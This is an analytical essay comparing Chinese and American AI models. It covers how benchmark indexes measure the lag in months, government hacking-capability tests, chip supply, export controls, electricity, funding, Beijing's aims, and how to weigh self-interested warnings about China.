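Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks (collections of test tasks). Because it estimates ability and difficulty together, it can compare models that didn't all take the same tests.

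On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scores 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1260, each give or take almost 30 points. Every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure). GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, so its odds are about 12 times as high (3^(460/200)). The table shows the effect on tasks of different difficulty.

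| DeepSeek's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 11% |

The same difference in ability between two models can look small on an easy test and large on a hard one. This causes much of the disagreement about how far Chinese models trail American ones.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 460 points below the best American model at the time. CAISI calculates the lag in months by finding when American models were at V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

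### Why DeepSeek got two months and CAISI got eight

DeepSeek rated V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, in its technical report. CAISI reran one of the tests DeepSeek had used, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mainly about which tests to count.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
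|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

On the top three tests, DeepSeek is close to the American models, and all three models score near the maximum. On the bottom three, none of which DeepSeek had reported, it is far behind. DeepSeek could not have run one of these, PortBench, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so the missing results don't prove that DeepSeek hid bad scores.

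Private tests have an advantage because the questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and developers can practise for the style of question even when the answers haven't leaked. A model that does well on familiar tests and badly on unfamiliar ones may owe its good scores to leaks or practice. It may also just be weaker at hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern, as the arithmetic above shows.

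Outsiders cannot check whether the tasks in private tests are fair. This matters a lot here because CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight and tested V4 Pro on hacking and abstract reasoning with only one benchmark each. The three tests on which DeepSeek did worst therefore carried about half the weight. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening while the index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls. When it first tested DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI reported "shortcomings and risks" and warned of dangers to national security.

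Several things count in CAISI's favour. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. In 2025 it said that DeepSeek lagged on cost, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put a newer Chinese model only six months behind. CAISI had tested the model's mathematics with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which raised its scores by 5 to 10 per cent. It also isn't obvious whether a biased American official would overstate or understate the gap, since a wide gap suggests that the chip controls are working and a narrow one suggests that the country needs more of them.

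### Epoch's index and the leaderboards

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a similar statistical method to combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch has also compared open-weight models, the best of which are now Chinese, with closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, up from three in a study the previous October. The average difference in score was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the same difference in score can be reported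 as a lag of four months or more than eight, depending on how it is converted into time.

The scores are also uncertain. In spring 2026, Epoch scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, which would make their order more reliable than the ranges suggest. Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian method, partly so that it can compare two models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

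Other measurements express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on public leaderboards, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg's research arm found that the gap shrank to 6 per cent in June, from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

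On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 6.6 points, or 4 per cent, below GPT-5.5. The best models have recently been gaining about 14 points a year, so the gap equals nearly six months of progress. The percentage means little unless a score of zero means no ability at all. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 0.6 per cent without any change in the models' abilities.

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives more weight to practical work such as coding and running software tools. At the end of April, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 on the index, compared with 54 for the best open-weight models and 60 for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released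 new models.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index in late October. It ranked fourth, and Artificial Analysis expected it to narrow the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Yet in early December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Newer American models may explain the difference, or the two articles may compare it with different models. EconoTimes gives the model's score as 46 or 47, which is lower than much weaker models scored in April, so Artificial Analysis must have changed its scale in between.

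### One model, several answers

A Chinese model's measured lag behind American models can depend heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3's lag on two indexes in the week of its launch. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a provisional score calculated by Epoch's method.

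The commentator's explanation is that agent tasks and short coding tasks make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is particularly good at these. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar slant. Of these, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking, chemistry or advanced mathematics. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35. When Epoch ran its own difficult mathematics test, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

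DeepSeek V4 Pro is an even better example, because the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested it too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI describes giving the model 70 short hacking tasks and a long simulated attack on a company's network.

| Who measured DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | benchmarks it chose | about 2 months |
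| UK AISI | short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | long simulated attack | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | five subjects, some private tests | about 8 months |

The lag grows as tasks become longer and less familiar. The lower figures may be more useful to a business that wants help with routine code. The higher ones are more relevant to which country will first have AI that can do a month's work unaided, though UK AISI treats its long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

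### Tests of hacking ability

Governments have tested hacking more closely than anything else because of its military uses. A week after K3's launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far the model got towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, which the testers didn't name. The American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 didn't do so in any.

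The testers also set K3 a simulated attack with 32 steps, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one out of ten attempts.

These results compare K3 with the American models that are best at hacking, with their safeguards switched off, which makes the gap look very large. Two weeks earlier, CAISI gave the same test of browser flaws to other American models. GPT-5.5, then less than three months old, scored 41 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent. The two sets of results may not be strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other. Still, K3 scored much closer to ordinary commercial models from the spring than to the strongest American ones.

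In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the estimate did not show whether open-weight models could match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

In October a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5, which had been at the frontier in June. That implies a lag of between four and five months. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models at hacking. On a small simulated network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be luck. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026)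 reported that K3.1 Pro succeeded once on a harder version and Mythos 5 never did. Neither could break into the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

Hacking tests may understate what Moonshot can do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. Some of the remaining gap in this area may therefore be Moonshot's choice.

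### What a lag in months leaves out

All these estimates date a model from its public release. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back even stronger models because they weren't sure the government would allow their release. scaling01 also thought that longer safety testing in America might hide another month of the lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but if American companies wait longer on average, the estimates understate the American lead.

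The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch found that models without this ability gained 6 points a year. A four-month lag is a gap of 2 points at the slower pace and almost 5 at the faster one.

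Hacking ability has grown faster still. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that it was doubling about every eight months, and later shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. A model with half the leader's ability would be eight months behind at the first rate but only 4.7 months behind at the second. UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell by a similar proportion over roughly the same period, so the best open-weight models may have cut their lag by several months without getting any closer to the leaders in ability.

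The lag also doesn't measure cost, where Chinese companies do better. When UK AISI compared tasks that both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 could solve reliably, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents. This advantage shrinks as Chinese models improve. On Artificial Analysis's index in July, V4 Pro cost 4 cents per task and GLM-5.2 32 cents, but Kimi K3 cost 94 cents, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A buyer who wanted nearly the best results could no longer save much by choosing a Chinese model.

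None of these tests has a model control a machine, so they would miss a Chinese lead in robotics. According to Caixin Global, Stanford's AI Index puts China ahead in robots and credits it with 41 per cent of top research papers, while America produced more leading models, 50 to China's 30. But the index also found that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real-world tasks, so China's lead is in a technology that can't yet do very much.

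### The trend since 2024

The performance gap that Gilad Abiri cited fell from nine per cent to two during 2024 and early 2025. Stanford's later figure of 2.7 per cent probably comes from the same kind of leaderboard. If so, nearly all the narrowing on that measure had happened by early 2025. The estimates of the lag in months have not fallen steadily since then.

| Models | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
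| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | UK AISI, hacking only | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models, study of October 2025 | Edwards and Emberson | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months (4 in hacking) |
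| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, by Epoch's method | 4 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | UK AISI, hacking only | 4 to 5 months |

Some of the apparent rapid progress in the lower half of the table comes from changes in the tests. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek had done badly. Chinese progress is also uneven. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model. 佘 writes that Chinese developers released little of note in the two months after K3's launch, while American companies released a series of leading models.

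The lags above describe the past, but the claim that China is about to overtake the United States is a forecast and needs a different measurement. scaling01 estimated from the trend that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. K3.1 Pro seems to have reached that level sooner, at least in hacking. If the trends continued further, Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's.

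State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* suggests that the test of whether China has taken the lead is whether a Chinese model can reach and hold first place on a major leaderboard covering a wide range of abilities. Breadth matters because GLM-5.2 has already topped a ranking for coding agents and K3 beat every American model at designing web pages, yet both were months behind on broader measures. Holding first place matters because K3 fell six places in two months without getting any worse.

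A warning that China was *about to* overtake the United States would have been accurate if the lag had kept shrinking over several releases, on private as well as public tests, and fast enough to reach zero by the date the speaker had in mind. UK AISI's figures come closest to that pattern. The midpoint of its range for the lag fell from eight months for 2025 models to five and a half in July 2026. At that pace, open-weight models would have caught up in hacking some time in 2028, but in December the institute found that the lag had stopped shrinking.

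## Chips, electricity, money and Beijing's aims

Test scores show how good a country's models were at release. Whether China can pass the United States depends more on what its companies can train over the next few years, which depends on their supply of chips, electricity and money. The outcome may also depend on whether the Chinese government is trying to win the race that American companies describe.

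### National shares of computing power

Researchers count AI computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip that does arithmetic twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, counts as two. By this measure, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI computing power added since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. The American advantage is therefore about seven to one, somewhat less than the ten to one in the Astral Codex Ten essay.

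Chinese companies can use more than this share suggests, because they also rent chips in other countries. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk added up chip shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western computing, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI work would need and got 2.8 million, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The colleague had already seen the first figure and admitted to a lot of guessing, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

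The contrast is sharper between the largest single sites. These matter because a developer usually trains a frontier model on one closely connected group of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the biggest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

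Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's computing capacity from satellite images of its roofs. The images showed the size and number of the cooling units, which limit how much heat a building can shed and so how much power its chips can draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips filled the racks, assuming four months between sale and use. The resulting range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They also searched other Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

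### Why Huawei trails Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 6 per cent at most. Other Chinese companies design AI chips too, but they compete for much of the same scarce memory and factory capacity.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million |
| AI chips expected in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
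| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Nvidia's leading chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, often limits how fast a trained model can answer questions, so Huawei's chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train on them. That is at least half of the 320,000 chips of this type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make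 this year.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. If each Huawei chip equals 0.76 H100s and each Nvidia chip equals 2.5, the Huawei system provides the computing power of about 290 H100s and the Nvidia rack 180. But the Huawei system takes up 16 racks and uses five times as many chips.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or obtained through smuggling, and that the stockpile will run out this year. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei,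 and will get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two figures puts Huawei's computing output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, because American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. China may start producing its own advanced chipmaking machines after that, so these estimates are a poor guide to the following decade.

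### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have supplied a large part of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Customs records also support the claim of large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

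At the current price of Nvidia's best chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $10 billion. That is about ten times the value of trade that Dario Amodei thought smugglers could easily hide, but it would buy far too few chips to match American companies.

Renting is simpler, because the chips never enter China. A Chinese company can send its data to a foreign data centre with Nvidia chips, train a model there and download the result. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post forecast that Chinese companies will have about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China.

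Three weeks after that forecast, the United States restricted the practice. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is 12 million on the US government's scale of chip performance. About 760 H100s would reach it, which is less than 1 per cent of the capacity at Horinger. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

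The Commerce Department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was targeting arrangements "involving data centers in third countries". In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had pointed out that if only foreign data centres were restricted, Chinese companies could rent chips inside the United States instead. It is too early to know whether they will, or how strictly officials will enforce the rule.

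### Have the controls slowed China or helped Huawei?

Jensen Huang predicted that a ban on Nvidia's chips would give Huawei a protected home market, and to some extent it has. Huawei's output is on course to nearly double in 2026, and DeepSeek is planning one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. Huang also expected Huawei to compete with Nvidia around the world. That hasn't happened yet, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand in China. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling the chips abroad.

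The shortage suggests that the controls have slowed China. Janet Egan, who co-wrote a report on chip exports for the think tank Center for a New American Security, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". Chinese technology leaders were also playing down expectations that they would overtake America, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). They may have had their own reasons for saying so, since Chinese executives who complain about chips, like American executives who complain about China, may be hoping for government help.

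A rough way to judge the controls is to compare the computing power China has gained from them with what it has lost. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if America sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. Even if Huawei would have made nothing without the controls, China would have lost more computing power than it gained.

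But China might not have bought three million chips. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Chinese customs officials initially blocked imports. Beijing reportedly cleared about 400,000 of the chips later in January, less than half of Huawei's output for the year. If Beijing would have protected Huawei anyway, the American controls have hurt China less than their supporters think and helped Huawei less than Huang thinks.

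Supporters also overstate how far behind Huawei is. The Council on Foreign Relations said that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. Huawei has no chance of achieving such an increase, but by Epoch AI's estimates, a hundredfold increase from its 2026 level would give it 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making this year.

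The controls have most likely slowed China so far and will probably keep doing so until about 2030. They may still help it in the longer run, if Chinese companies learn to make everything they once imported. Nobody can measure that yet, partly because Beijing was already trying to build its own chip industry before the controls began.

### When electricity matters more than chips

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. It plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union's entire capacity (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, The Straits Times). American developers wait years to connect to the grid. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years, and waiting times for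 important grid components have doubled in three years. The United States doesn't make enough transformers and imports some of them from China.

How much computing a country can add depends on whichever is scarcer, chips or power. The table compares the power a year's supply of new chips would need with the generating capacity each country added in 2024, using the figures OpenAI gave the White House. The Chinese column includes only Huawei's chips, and the American column includes 72 per cent of Nvidia's output, the assumed US share.

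| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New chips in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 16.6 million |
| Power for each | 2.1 kilowatts | 0.7 kilowatts |
| Total power | 1.8 gigawatts | 11.6 gigawatts |
| Generating capacity added in a year | 429 gigawatts | 51 gigawatts |
| Share of the new capacity | 0.4% | 23% |

The Chinese power figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which estimates that the site draws 170 megawatts. The American figure is assumed to be a third of that, because Nvidia's chips are more efficient. The table leaves out cooling and counts every power station at full capacity, which wind and solar farms never reach. But even large corrections would not change the result for China, which could power all of Huawei's chips with a tiny part of the generating capacity it builds each year, so more power stations would hardly increase its computing power.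 In America, data centres compete with every other user for a much smaller supply, and delays in connecting them can leave chips idle.

Cheap power helps China a little, because it makes inefficient chips less expensive to run and lets companies keep old ones in use for longer. Data-centre capacity shows how limited this help is. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's total capacity, including ordinary data centres as well as those for AI, at over 24 gigawatts and America's at 56. America therefore leads by little more than two to one in data-centre capacity, but by seven to one in AI computing.

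Electricity would become an advantage for China if it could get many more chips. Three million H200s would need only a few gigawatts, which China could supply far more easily than the United States. Elon Musk's prediction that China will far surpass everyone else in computing power therefore depends on a supply of chips that China doesn't have. OpenAI's warning about the "electron gap" is sounder if it means that a shortage of power could slow American companies down. If it means that China is about to overtake them, it assumes that export controls will fail or that Washington will lift them.

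### Private and state money

Chinese companies spend much less on AI than American companies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, estimated that China's AI build-out was 15 to 20 per cent the size of America's. Rhodium expected Chinese capital spending on AI to double to $139 billion in 2026 and to reach $193 billion in 2027. At that ratio, American spending in 2026 would be roughly $700 billion to $930 billion.

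Chinese developers also earn less from their models. Six leading Chinese AI companies together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they have less to reinvest and less to show lenders. The state could in principle make up the difference, but it would need another $550 billion to $800 billion to match American spending in 2026, and Chinese companies would then struggle to find enough chips to buy.

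Nobody knows how much the Chinese state spends on AI, and estimates vary widely because researchers count different things. Much of the support comes through government-backed investment funds, which announce a target and then raise money from state companies, local governments and private investors over several years. Suppose a fund announces a target of 100 billion yuan, of which the government will contribute 20 billion over ten years. Researchers could reasonably report state spending of 100 billion yuan, 20 billion, or 2 billion a year.

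Other support never appears in an AI budget. A city may offer a data centre cheap land and electricity, and a state bank may lend to it at a low rate. A researcher who includes chip factories and police cameras will get a far larger total than one who counts only research grants. Military projects are partly secret, and central and local governments may both report the same project. Even physical capacity is hard to count. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, although anyone can check them against actual buildings.

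This uncertainty makes it hard to test Alexandr Wang's 2023 claim that China was spending three times as much on AI as the American government. His figure for China, $14.75 billion, covered the whole market, and it implies that he put American government spending at about $4.9 billion. If the Chinese state accounted for a third of that market, the two governments spent about the same amount.

If chip subsidies and cheap loans are included, the Chinese state could well have spent three times $4.9 billion, and Wang's claim might hold. But a fair comparison would also have to include American subsidies for chip factories, which were large too. The claim is unproven for government spending alone, and it is wrong for total national spending, since America now spends five to seven times as much as China.

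Total spending, public and private, is a better guide than state spending alone to who will build the best models, because a chip does the same work whether a government or a company pays for it. State money matters more if private investors lose confidence, because Beijing could keep paying for unprofitable data centres through a crash that forced American companies to stop building.

### Does Beijing want to reach AGI first?

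China's published plans support much of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the Chinese race to superintelligence is largely an American story. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It mainly aims to use AI throughout the economy to raise growth and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

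China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A country benefits from such inventions much more by using them widely than by having them a few months before anyone else. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (Chan (2026)). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

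A government might leave its most ambitious programme out of its published plans, but a race to AGI by the methods American developers use would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, according to Transformer, and Cottier and Bye's search for large sites found nothing close to the size of Colossus 2. These findings are better evidence than the wording of a plan, though they can't rule out a project spread over many ordinary buildings.

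The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have said their companies want AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). These companies have much less money for it than their American rivals. Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

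Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics can reply that Beijing might change its mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay about what could happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", and expected China to be a formidable adversary. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes China as already "mobilizing the power of the state to close the gap", though a government can try to catch up in technology without aiming for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might one day become powerful enough for the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely. If Chinese leaders came to believe this was about to happen, they would have the same reason to race as American leaders.

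China's aims may also be modest partly because it is short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the shortage does limit Beijing's aims, they could change when it ends. Selling chips to China on the grounds that Beijing isn't racing could therefore make racing more attractive.

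Even without a race to AGI, China might lead in the uses of AI that it cares about. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners on eight parts of the AI industry. It puts China ahead in raw materials, energy and connected devices, and the G7 group ahead in chips, cloud computing, communications networks and digital services. It ranks the two sides level on models, although most measurements show China's models lagging. China's lead in connected devices should help it put AI into factories and cars, but it trails in digital services, so it hasn't won the contest over applications either.

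If Beijing decided to race, its quickest option would be to take over the chips that Chinese companies already have. ChinaTalk puts these at 2.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. But some of them are in foreign data centres, Huawei's and Nvidia's chips don't work together easily, and the companies would have little computing power left to serve their customers. Washington could respond by pooling several times as much computing power. Chinese leaders could change their aims within months, but unless American companies sold them chips, they would probably need until after 2030 to make enough to outbuild the United States.

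## How to weigh a warning from someone who profits by it

American AI companies stand to gain from most of the warnings they give about China. The warnings may still be true, but the companies' interest affects how much an official can learn from hearing them.

### What a warning adds

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will overtake the United States in AI within two years. A company that wants a subsidy then tells her that it will. The warning helps the company's case, so the company would give it with probability 0.9 if the threat were real and 0.8 if it were not. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others. Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, gives her new estimate:

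P(threat | warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 22%

Out of 100 such situations, the threat would be real in 20, and the company would warn her in 18 of those. It would also warn her in 64 of the 80 where there was no threat. Only 18 of its 82 warnings would be right, so hearing one would raise her estimate of the chance of a real threat only from 20% to about 22%.

Now suppose that the warning would hurt the speaker, as when a chipmaker tells its shareholders that a Chinese rival is taking its customers. The company might say this only 50 per cent of the time when it was true, and 5 per cent of the time when it was false. The official's estimate would then rise to 71 per cent.

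| Speaker | Warns if the threat is real | Warns if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| Loses from the warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% | 12% |

The official learns more when a company that would profit from a warning doesn't give one than when it does. She cuts her estimate almost in half if the company doesn't warn, and raises it by only two points if it does.

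The weight of a warning depends on how many times more likely it is to be given if China is overtaking the United States than if it isn't, not on whether the speaker is honest. An executive who sincerely sees a Chinese threat in every piece of news would warn about as often as a cynic, and the official should give his warnings about as little weight. The charge that Anthropic is dogmatic about China would therefore, if true, weaken its testimony as much as a true charge that it is selling something.

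Hearing the same warning from several companies adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten companies independently reached the same view and gave the same self-interested warning, the official's estimate would rise to 45 per cent. But companies read the same reports and want similar policies, so the tenth warning may add almost nothing to the first.

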